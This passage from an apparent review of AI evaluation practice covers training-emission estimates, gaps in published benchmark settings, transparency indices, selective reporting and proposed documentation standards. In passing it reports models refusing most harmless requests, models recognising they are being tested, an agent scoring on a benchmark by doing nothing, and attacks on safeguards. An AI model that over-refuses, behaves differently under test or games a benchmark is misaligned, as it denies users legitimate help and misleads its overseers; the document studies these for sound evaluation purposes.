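1. Operations: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²
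2. Chip time: an Nvidia A100 running at 35% of its peak speed does about 1.09 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the job takes about 214,000 chip-hours.
3. Electricity: 214,000 hours × 0.4 kW × a PUE of 1.2 = about 103,000 kWh
4. Carbon: 103,000 kWh × 0.445 kg/kWh (a world average) = about 46 tonnes

If the chips really ran at half the assumed speed but drew the same power, the answer would double.

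*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) applied a more detailed version of this method to 5,227 popular open models on Hugging Face. For models whose developers had published emissions figures, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published value, and 82% were within a factor of three.

These percentages exclude 46 of the team's initial 338 disclosures because they looked wrong. In one, the figure for training a text classifier was 0.04 g, equivalent to about one second of computing on a single chip. In another, the figure for a 7-billion-parameter model was 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for the much larger GPT-3. The team also left out the estimates with the smallest and largest errors. Including them would lower the 74% to about 72%.

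An estimate can be correct and still differ from the published figure, because disclosures use different boundaries. *Hugging Carbon* estimates 30 tonnes for OLMoE, one of the models in the 2025 Allen Institute study. The published figure is 18 tonnes, but it leaves out the host machines. Multiplying it by 1.74 gives 31 tonnes, so the difference in boundaries could explain the whole gap.

The estimates for other models are probably less accurate. For about half of the popular repositories in its initial pool, the team had no information beyond the number of parameters. Fewer than 0.2% of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face disclose any energy or carbon figure. This percentage understates how common disclosure is, because many of the repositories are copies or converted versions of existing models that involved no new training. Among the 5,227 popular models, 5.6% had a usable emissions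 figure.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training these popular models emitted about 60,000 tonnes in total, plus or minus 24,000. They count only the final training of released open models, so they leave out failed and exploratory runs, hardware manufacture, everyday use and all closed models. Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes for Large 2, about a third of their total, but its figure includes hardware and perhaps 18 months of use.

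## What published reports leave out, and why

Few published results come with the settings needed to reproduce them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in one database and counted what was missing. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric (the rule that turns graded answers into a score). For each combination, they checked for the temperature and maximum output length, and for agents, also the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

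| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations without at least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Combinations without a maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Combinations without a temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent combinations without a plan or limits | 100% |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 |

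A combination can meet the requirements without a random seed or any hardware information, so even the 3.5% without a gap may not be reproducible.

The last row needs more caution because the 181 groups are a tiny part of the database and organisations did not choose at random which results to publish. Among all pairs with results from more than one party, the paper reports a much lower share with differences above the threshold, 7.2%. The threshold also does not account for chance. In the re-runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, scores on the 30 problems of AIME'24 typically had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Two runs of the same model with the same settings would then differ by more than 5 points about 48% of the time.

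### Gaps in the report or in the database

A field in the database may be empty even though the original report gave the setting. Some records come from converters that read the output of test software, others from volunteers or from leaderboards that the project copied from the web. A leaderboard may list only scores, while the temperature is in an appendix or code repository that the copying program never opened. *Evaluation Cards* calls the gaps "properties of the public reporting record", but this is true only of the sources the team collected. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, invites visitors to its website to report missing numbers with a source.

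The paper's figures suggest that some of the gaps arose when the project collected the results. The database contains both the developer's result and a third party's for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The third parties' records include 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records include 0.0%. Each pair has two settings, so a single recorded temperature would have raised the developers' figure to about 0.3%. Developers differ a lot in how much they publish, so a zero for all of them may reflect how the project gathered their results.

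The same doubt applies to the finding that the median benchmark has documentation for only 10.7% of the fields, or about three of 28. Much of this documentation comes from cards that another program generates. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card, so the median benchmark probably lacks one, however good its original paper is.

Some settings may also be missing because they don't apply. Likelihood scoring, for example, needs no temperature or output limit, because the model generates no text.

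Information about models is hard to collect automatically, partly because developers don't use a common layout for their documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards, the information pages that accompany models on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about evaluation alone appeared under 52 of them, so a program that searches for a single heading, such as "Evaluation settings", will miss a lot.

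Searching the original reports for the settings missing from 200 randomly chosen incomplete records would estimate the share of false gaps to within about 7 percentage points. Until someone does this, the 96.5% figure is good evidence that people who rely on public databases will seldom find the settings they need, but weaker evidence about what developers and evaluators wrote.

### Audits of the original documents

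In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) scored twelve papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-answering benchmarks averaged 0.66.

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the container image, which is the stored copy of the simulated computer that the agent works on. A code calculated from the image's contents would let a second team check that it had the same one. Without it, the team might unknowingly use a different version of some installed program. The sample is very small, and Moghadasi did all the scoring himself in one pass, so another reader might have scored the papers differently.

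Studies that use LLM judges have similar gaps. *LLJ Cards* (2026) notes that even studies that try to document their judge may call it "ChatGPT" without a version, or leave out settings and parts of the prompt. A team trying to reproduce the study may then use a different judge, which can shift the ratings considerably, as the CounselBench results showed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI developers on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to rules for users. The 13 companies scored in 2025 averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

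Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 the index relied on reports from the companies, but this time the team had to collect the information for six companies by hand, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both taken part in 2024. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so some of Mistral's 37-point drop may be due to its not preparing one. Amazon lost only 2 points and Google 6.

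However, some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, electricity use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025.

Only 14 of the 100 indicators are about capabilities, risks and safeguards, so the overall score is a poor guide to a company's evaluations. On those 14, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish results but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, so it is hard for readers to judge whether a high test score reflects memorised answers.

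Transparency scores depend on the choice of criteria, as benchmark scores do. Mamirov and colleagues give xAI about 80%, while the index gives it 14 out of 100. They assign 45% of the total to safety tests and critical risks, while 34 of the index's 100 indicators cover training data and other resources for building a model. They also had three language models grade web search results, whereas people graded for the index. Neither total shows whether a company states its number of runs, so a regulator who wants to know that would have to look it up separately.

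### Social and environmental effects

Developers publish even less about the effects of their models on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each topic, a report received a score for detail:

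- 0 if it did not mention the topic
- 1 for a vague remark, such as "We check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context

The average was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. Some of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. It looked for third-party work by searching for each topic, so nearly everything it found had something to say about it. A developer's report, by contrast, scored 0 for every topic it left out. A fair reading is that third parties usually explain the evaluations they publish, and that developers often publish none. (The paper's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average only 0.56, so the 0.77 probably also includes reports that developers published later.)

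The scores also measure only detail. A badly designed test can receive a 3 if its authors describe it fully.

Environmental reporting has fallen the most. The table combines the quarterly averages into years, weighted by the number of models:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
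| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The paper dates the environmental decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but the average for the first three quarters of that year was already only 0.63. The companies in the sample change from year to year, so part of the fall may come from newcomers that never reported their environmental impact. Newcomers can't explain all of it, because individual companies also became less open. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

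Release reports don't include what companies publish later. Mistral scores 0.0 for environmental costs even though it published a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model in July 2025, long after the model's launch. Such a study is still valuable, but it comes too late for a customer who chose the model in its first months.

Luccioni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then dropped sharply. They also found that, among the 20 most used models on OpenRouter in May 2025, models without any environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of the tokens. Another 14% went to models whose developers had released enough information for an outside estimate, and 2% went to Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the 20 with published figures.

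OpenRouter does not cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the 84% is not a share of all AI use. It also dates from just before OpenAI, Mistral and Google published their per-request figures in the summer of 2025.

### Estimates that fill the gap

When companies publish nothing, journalists and researchers use whatever number they can find, such as the 3 Wh figure for a ChatGPT query discussed in the previous section. Of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined, 75 gave an energy estimate for a ChatGPT query without mentioning its uncertainty or even its source. Only five called for caution or more transparency.

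Another popular claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, comes from a 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues. The study estimated 284 tonnes for an automated search through many possible model designs, which developers rarely carry out. It estimated as little as 12 kilograms for some ordinary training jobs. A table with the 284-tonne figure spread on social media and in the press without this context, and nine of the 100 articles repeated the comparison with cars.

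Applied to every model, the five-car figure greatly overestimates emissions from the small ones, but it also underestimates those from the largest. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the five-car figure.

Weak figures can also make AI look better than the evidence allows. A 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group claimed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10%. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the firm based this figure on its experience with clients and did not publish the detailed calculations. Later research and news coverage repeated the estimate, even though savings in a few companies are no basis for a worldwide figure.

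### Publishing only the best results

A report can state every setting correctly and still mislead if its authors ran other tests and kept them private. Suppose a developer builds several versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 70%. Chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected result depends on the number of versions:

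| Versions tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 73.1% |
| 27 | 74.0% |

A rival that tested a single, equally good model would appear up to 4 points worse. If the developer retested the chosen version on new questions, the advantage would disappear on average. Readers who know how many versions the developer tested can at least allow for the effect.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 model versions there before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that all developers are welcome to submit more models and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public cannot use.

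LMArena's reply reasonably answers the complaint about unequal access, although a small laboratory can't afford to build 27 versions. But the statistical problem remains, because the winning version's score will be too high on average unless it is based on votes cast after the developer chose it. LMArena could solve much of this by stating how many versions each developer tested, without naming them or giving their scores.

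Developers can also choose which settings to report. The attack method described earlier, for example, succeeded on 81% of requests under its best setting and 16% on average. A report that gave only the 81% figure and described that setting accurately would contain nothing false. A second team repeating the test would probably get a similar number and might never learn about the other 35 settings.

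Leaving out whole benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a company compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 independent benchmarks, and the new model is no better, so it has a 50% chance of scoring higher on each one. It then has a 98% chance of scoring higher on at least six, and the company can publish a table of those six improvements in its launch announcement. Other teams may reproduce all six results without finding out about the other 14 benchmarks.

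Third parties are more likely to find such omissions if they run the same kinds of test. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, the developer is the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmark results but 0.8% of safety benchmark results. Agent tests are expensive and depend heavily on the scaffold, so third-party checks are least common for the tests that leave developers the most choices.

### Reasons for leaving details out

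Some omissions protect the public or the test itself. Others protect the company, and many have no better explanation than that nobody asked. The reasons cover different details:

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | dangerous questions and answers, successful attack prompts | number of questions and attempts, ordinary sampling settings, the judge's error rate |
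| Contamination | most test questions, and transcripts that contain them | temperature, number of runs, prompt template, scoring rule |
| Trade secrets | training methods, private scaffolds, efficiency of the hardware | settings that any customer can choose, number of runs, list of equipment in an energy figure |
| Cost | extra runs, human labels, new energy meters | the number of runs that took place, and their settings |
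| Legal exposure | sources of training data, some internal findings | temperature, number of runs, model version |
| Lack of demand | nothing | all of the above |

**Hazardous content.** Evaluators withhold some test material because it could help people cause harm. Questions about building weapons can't be withdrawn once they are on the internet. A list of prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would show attackers how to bypass them, and even a summary may reveal which approach worked. ISED advises evaluators to share such material only with vetted recipients, such as the developer or a government institute. Evaluators can still publish how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps some invented examples.

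Publishing a sampling setting could occasionally be hazardous too. If a model's safeguards fail only at an unusual temperature, that temperature is part of the attack, and the evaluator has good reason to tell the developer before publishing it. This does not apply to a test at the default temperature. There is rarely a good reason to withhold the number of attempts per request, and readers can't interpret an attack success rate without it.

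The risk of contamination is a strong reason to keep most questions private. Transcripts that repeat the questions must also stay private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find grading errors. But an evaluator can publish the full prompt template with a made-up question, along with the extraction rule and every setting.

Companies may leave out details to protect trade secrets. According to Mamirov and colleagues, detailed documentation can expose a company's training methods, data sources or model design. If only one company discloses this information, its rivals gain from it without sharing their own. A scaffold may have taken months to develop and may itself be a product. Energy figures are sensitive too, because a rival that knows how much electricity and what hardware each request uses can estimate what the company pays to serve it.

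Sometimes the developer does not have the information. One developer interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* said that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". Without the location, nobody can tell which grid's carbon intensity to use when estimating emissions.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the number of runs or the temperature, which customers can often set themselves. A company with a secret scaffold could publish a second score obtained with a public scaffold. It could also say whether its energy figure includes idle machines and cooling, without giving the amount for each. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a commercial developer can disclose much more than most do, although a leading company may have more to lose.

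Good documentation takes staff time and money, and the information is often spread over several teams. Engineers know the settings, safety staff know the risks, and a communications department may write the public report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports interviews from September 2025 with ten people who work for model developers. One, at a non-profit, mentioned a shortage of research staff, and another described designing new evaluations as "incredibly time consuming". A small university group may also be unable to pay for ten runs of an agent benchmark or for people to check an LLM judge, so strict reporting rules would burden such groups most.

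Writing "one run at temperature 0.8" takes almost no effort, because the evaluation harness already has the number of runs and the temperature. If the team saved a run record, it can copy the settings into the report. If it didn't, the lack of a record is a more serious problem than leaving the settings out of the report.

**Legal exposure.** A full account of training data could help authors and publishers sue for copyright infringement. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of such lawsuits may help explain why no company adequately reports the overlap between its training data and its tests. A company could publish the percentage of test questions found in its training data without naming the sources, but even that would confirm that it had trained on certain websites.

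Publishing safety findings also carries a legal risk. If a company reports that its model gave dangerous advice in 3% of tests, an injured customer's lawyer can use the report to argue that the company knew of the danger. A rival that never ran the test has no such report to be used against it so, on this argument, the law can punish the more careful company. Some researchers therefore propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that disclose problems in good faith. These risks do not justify withholding the temperature or the number of runs behind a result that the company has already decided to publish.

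Companies also fear for their reputation. In the interviews, one developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they do not want to look bad. Part of this fear is reasonable, because a company that counts idle machines and cooling will publish a higher energy figure than one that counts only its chips, and newspapers may rank the two without noticing the difference. Companies therefore have a good reason to want shared reporting rules.

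Reports leave out some details because few people ask for them. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Customers ask for a benchmark score but seldom for the output limit used in the test. A company can fairly say that it serves its customers by spending its time improving the product instead of reporting such details.

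The transparency index and the interviews both suggest that companies publish more when buyers care. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Developers report on sensitive content more consistently than on any other social topic, and interviewees linked this to corporate customers' fear of toxic output. The sample of ten is too small to represent the industry, and few people from outside Europe and North America responded.

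However, buyers can't easily ask for details they have never heard of. A hospital that compares two models by their published scores may not know that one score comes from a single run and the other from a vote over many runs. In interviews for *Evaluation Cards*, nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility as a concern, so there is demand among people who know how the tests work, but they usually aren't the ones who sign the contracts.

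## Documentation standards for evaluations

A shared standard would help buyers who don't know which details to ask for. Since 2025 several groups have proposed one, usually as a list of questions for evaluators or developers to answer. Some proposals cover a benchmark in general, some cover a single run of it, and others cover one model's results on many benchmarks.

### Who writes the record, and when

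NIST published its draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guide is for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems, and it covers their work in order, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. The International Network built on it in a guide for third-party evaluators, which was published in July 2026 and still links to the draft.

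The International Network wants evaluators to write much of the record as they work. For example, each time they change a prompt, they should note what they changed, why, and how the result changed. The guide mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves out agent tests, refusal tests, attempts to bypass safeguards and trials with people, so it does not cover most of the safety tests described earlier.

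In its companion post, ISED asks that the final report of any evaluation state the purpose, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest, such as a business relationship with the developer. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more often and points to one from CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft guide. It says templates must stay flexible because overly rigid rules could encourage gaming.

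*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers preparing a system card. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives (such as human graders or an LLM judge), so at most 23 apply to one test. A developer gets half a point for meeting an item's minimum and a full point for giving more detail. For example, reporting a confidence interval earns half a point, and also stating the number of runs earns the full point.

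A benchmark's developers can describe it once for everyone who uses it. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers 27 questions for this purpose. Its example for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that uses GPT-4 as its judge, records that the judge agreed with people 80% of the time. This is useful to anyone who runs MT-Bench, but a factsheet cannot show which model version or settings a later evaluator used.

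*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results, which the developer would publish wherever people get the model. The summary gives the metric and prompting method for each score, and has space for safety tests and third-party assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to give readers a way to challenge a claim and to publish a timetable for replies.

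*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) is for researchers writing papers on systems with several stages, such as a model that searches a set of documents before it answers. To re-run an evaluation of such a system, a second team may need the prompts, the judge's settings, a saved copy of the documents and a record of the intermediate steps.

The table compares the documentation requested in five of the proposals. "In general" means that the document describes a benchmark's usual procedure, not the settings of a particular run.

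| Item | International Network | ISED | STREAM | Eval Factsheets | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or capability tested | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model version | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prompts | yes | yes | outline, or more for a full point | in general | yes |
| Temperature and similar settings | yes | yes | for a full point | in general | no |
| Number of runs | yes | no | for a full point | in general | no |
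| Interval or other uncertainty | yes | yes | yes | in general | no |
| Checks on an automatic grader | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Human or other comparison score | suggested | other models' scores | yes, or a reason for having none | yes | no |
| Example question | no | suggested for secret tests | yes | no | no |
| Full logs | yes, to keep | no | no | no | no |

The proposals also differ on where the information should appear. Bordes and colleagues want many system cards to refer to the same factsheet, which saves work. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information given only in another document, because readers may miss it. A reference can also point to the wrong version of a test, as could have happened with the virology test below.

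### A virology test in a system card

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All three cards include a form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. The table shows some of STREAM's items for this test in the o3 card:

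| STREAM item | In the o3 card | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score | reported: 59%, the same as for the earlier o1 | o3 seems no better than o1 |
| Answer format | partly reported: the model picks one answer, with no explanation of how this affects the result | the test may be too easy to separate the two models |
| Human score | reported | the model's score has a point of comparison |
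| Uncertainty | absent | the precision of the 59% is unclear |
| Example question | absent | it is hard to judge the difficulty or relevance of the test |
| Full details of elicitation | absent | a better prompt or more attempts might have raised the score |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | absent | OpenAI could have read a higher score in the same way |

The answer format mattered. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 probably had improved. OpenAI could not have mentioned SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, which was published after the o3 card, but it could have warned that picking one answer is easier. The o3 card does explain a change of format for another test, which OpenAI had converted from multiple choice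 to written answers.

The evaluation in the o3 card also used an early set of questions that differs slightly from the final set, so a link to the published benchmark would have led readers to a description of a somewhat different test.

The missing confidence interval also matters because it would show how precise the score is. For a score of 59%, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 69% on a test of 100 questions and from about 53% to 65% on a test of 300.

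Google's card gives an interval for the virology test but no human score. Reed and colleagues looked up expert scores for the six chemical and biological tests in that card and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so the comparison favours Gemini. STREAM has an item for such differences.

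Anthropic's card describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no example. Readers can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan, and the two abilities would suggest very different levels of risk.

Across all the tests, at least one card met each of 16 items at least partly, and no card met any of the other seven. Developers could therefore fill many gaps by copying one another's reporting. The assessment involved some judgement, and all three assessors had helped to write STREAM, though they asked the companies to comment on a draft. The cards came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what developers published without it and are a poor guide to current cards. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

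### A minimum record

The table below combines the proposals into a minimum record. Each item comes from one of the proposals, affects results in a way that earlier sections described, or both. A safety test needs the items listed for capability tests as well as its own.

| Type of result | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability test** | model version and host | International Network; scores differed between hosts for every model Epoch AI compared |
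| | benchmark version and number of questions | STREAM; Epoch AI revised FrontierMath because of errors in 42% of its problems |
| | full prompt | International Network; changing one separator moved MMLU scores by 16 to 46 points |
| | temperature, output limit and reasoning effort | International Network; changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points |
| | rule for extracting and grading answers | ISED; changing the maths grader moved some scores by about 6 points |
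| | runs per question, how the evaluator combined them, and an interval | STREAM; scores of small models on AIME'24 typically varied by about 5 points between runs |
| | for agents, the scaffold, tools and limits | STREAM; GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% at maximum effort, depending on the harness |
| **Safety test** | how the team chose the requests | only one of ten "harmful" political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy |
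| | attempts per request | a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts |
| | which safeguards were on | STREAM |
| | the judge's error rates for each model | STREAM; three judges gave the same attack method success rates from 2.7% to 96% |
| | refusals of harmless requests | Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them |
| | signs that the model recognised the test | International Network |
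| **Energy figure** | equipment counted | Google's figure is 0.10 or 0.24 Wh, depending mainly on the boundary |
| | median or mean, and the kind of request | a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy |
| | how many requests share a chip | energy per prompt varied about 20-fold for one model |
| | method for the grid's carbon intensity | Google's carbon figure almost triples with the location-based method |
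| | where the water use occurs | adding power stations raises Google's figure from 0.26 mL to between 0.6 and 1.0 mL |
| | for training, which runs | the final runs produced 15% of Olmo 3's emissions |

The proposals in this section are about test scores, so the reasons given for the energy items are all measured effects. Bordes and colleagues mention energy only as one of many things a test can measure.

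Most of a capability record fits in a few lines. For the invented chemistry test from the first section, those lines could read: "We tested the model version of 3 March 2026 on the developer's own service, using all 200 questions from benchmark version 1.1 and the prompt in the appendix. We used a temperature of 0.8, a limit of 4,000 tokens and standard reasoning effort. We counted the last standalone letter as the answer. The mean score over five runs was 71.3%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 77% for similar questions."

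### Deciding the rules before the test

Preregistering a study means recording the plan before collecting data. In the International Network's version, evaluators also review and approve the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing.

Suppose a team tests whether a model can solve laboratory problems and gets scores of 58%, 61% and 64% with three different prompts. If the team has not decided in advance which score counts, it can publish the 58% and say that the model falls below a 60% danger threshold. If it registered in advance that the highest score would count, it has to report the 64% and test further.

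McCaslin and colleagues use a similar threshold in one of their examples, where science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't give expert advice in a laboratory, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence that it can. STREAM therefore asks developers to say which scores would count as evidence for or against a capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test.

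The Claude Opus 4 card gave thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but neither company's card explained which combination of results would have led to a different conclusion about overall risk. Developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed formula. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an example of worrying results in advance without binding themselves to it.

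Evaluators can't plan everything, because a new model may need different prompts and the software may contain bugs. They can register the final questions, scoring rule and threshold, and still tune the prompt on separate questions. They can also add analyses later, such as the biology trial's estimate of a 1.42-fold improvement, if they label them as unplanned.

STREAM does not cover randomized controlled trials, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for them. The guidelines would require a p-value below 0.005 for a new claim about cause and effect, instead of the usual 0.05. The biology trial's result for growing cells among regular attenders (P = 0.025) would not meet this threshold.

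Kelly and colleagues also describe levels of openness. At the first level, researchers say whether they preregistered the study and shared their data. At the next, they publish the plan, data and code. An independent party then confirms that the code gives the reported results and that the plan is complete and predates the data. The highest level requires evidence from repeating the research. A study can support stronger claims when others can check more of this.

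### Different details for different readers

Some evaluators can't publish everything, so ISED recommends layered disclosure, in which the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers each see different details. In an invented test of attacks on a model's safeguards, the layers might be:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | 500 requests, ten attempts each, a 12% success rate, the judge's error rates and a harmless sample request |
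| Government institute | all of the above, plus the requests, replies and attack prompts |
| Developer | the public details, plus the attacks that worked and the replies they produced |

Of the private requests, the developer needs only the successful attacks to repair its safeguards. It could spoil the test by training on the rest.

Under STREAM (McCaslin et al.), a developer can withhold a hazardous detail without losing points if it shares the detail with an independent party and includes a statement from that party in the system card. STREAM also allows developers to redact parts of an example question. Its example hides the pathogen's name and the trait to be changed but still shows that the model has to write a detailed laboratory procedure.

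Such a statement is useful only if it is specific. "An outside expert reviewed our tests" could describe a short phone call. A better statement would say that the reviewer read all the prompts, confirmed that the safeguards were off and re-graded 100 replies. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they know which checks they are relying on.

### Whether people use the standards

Model cards, proposed in 2019, are the most widely adopted reporting format, according to McCaslin and colleagues. Several leading developers now publish a document under this name or a similar one, but the contents vary. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 section names in its sample. Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms and checklists in general, arguing that filling them in by hand repeats work already done for system cards and that few teams have adopted them.

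Checklists have spread at machine-learning conferences, especially since NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, but many papers still omit important details. Pattnayak and Bhatia examined 55 papers on multi-stage systems from 2022 to 2025 and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness, such as a seed, and 61% lacked a record of the intermediate steps. Some of these systems are newer than the checklist, so the audit is stronger evidence that the checklist needs new items than that the old ones failed.

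Other fields offer better evidence that requirements work. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that journals that required data sharing published more reproducible results, though those journals may also attract more careful authors, which would explain part of the difference. Journals can enforce such requirements by rejecting papers that lack data, but companies don't need an editor's approval to publish system cards. Kelly and colleagues also cite an estimate that about a quarter of articles in fields with sharing requirements contain serious coding errors. Sharing code lets other people find such errors but does not prevent them.

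McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the extra documentation work by providing a three-page template with items that often take only a few sentences. They also consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies. A team that lacks the resources to check its LLM judge against human graders can still earn the full point for that item by saying so and explaining why. This is fair to small teams, but it means a high total score doesn't show that a test is good.

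A total score can also mislead because it doesn't show which items a report lacks. Two reports could each earn 15 of 20 points, though one omits the model version, the prompts and the number of runs, while the other omits a forecast of future scores and details of how the team recruited its experts. Only the second report gives another team much chance of reproducing the result. Anyone who grades reports should therefore publish the result for each item, and buyers should check the items they need.

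A completed form can also be unclear. The example factsheet for MT-Bench gives its size as 80 questions but also describes it as a "continuous arena with periodic updates", so readers can't tell whether the questions change. In the example cards by Dhar and colleagues, "N.A" sometimes means that a developer used a different prompting method and sometimes that nobody stated the metric. The card for a small Qwen model gives no metric for six of its 11 capability scores. Separate codes for "does not apply" and "not reported" would remove this ambiguity.

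In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent empty answers by asking narrow questions. For example, they ask whether anyone reviewed the answer key independently, rather than how the developer made the test. Narrow questions do less to prevent selective reporting. They ask developers to publish results from other test conditions or to say that they tried none, but outsiders can't check that answer without the logs. A developer could also run only the tests that are easiest to document.

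McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can fully meet their STREAM standard even if the test is badly flawed, so nobody should use STREAM alone to judge whether a model is safe. Perfect documentation would not have changed the score of the agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. But a full record would include the agent's empty replies, and a reader who saw them would quickly realise that something was wrong with the test.

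### Letting software keep the record

The harness can save most of a run record automatically. *Every Eval Ever* provides a common format for these records, with one file per evaluation and an optional second layer for answers to individual questions. Converters translate the output of popular harnesses and leaderboards into this format. By June 2026, the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

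Reuel and colleagues built *Evaluation Cards*, a website that combines these records with information about the models and with benchmark descriptions that another program drafts using a language model. The website flags missing settings and differences between sources. It also replaces vague labels with full paths. For instance, it identifies GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced problems of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Evaluators don't have to complete every field, because Reuel and colleagues consider a partial record better than none.

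Automation saves evaluators from copying settings by hand. However, converters can miss settings, as the gaps in the *Evaluation Cards* database suggest, and a language model may misread a paper when drafting a benchmark description. Evaluators still have to decide which parts of the full logs are safe to publish.

Software also can't record decisions that people make outside it. It can save every run, but evaluators can still upload only the best one. They still have to write down why they chose a benchmark, which result would have changed their minds and who paid for the work. These entries are short, and evaluators should know what to write before the first run.

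## Independent re-runs, audits and legal duties

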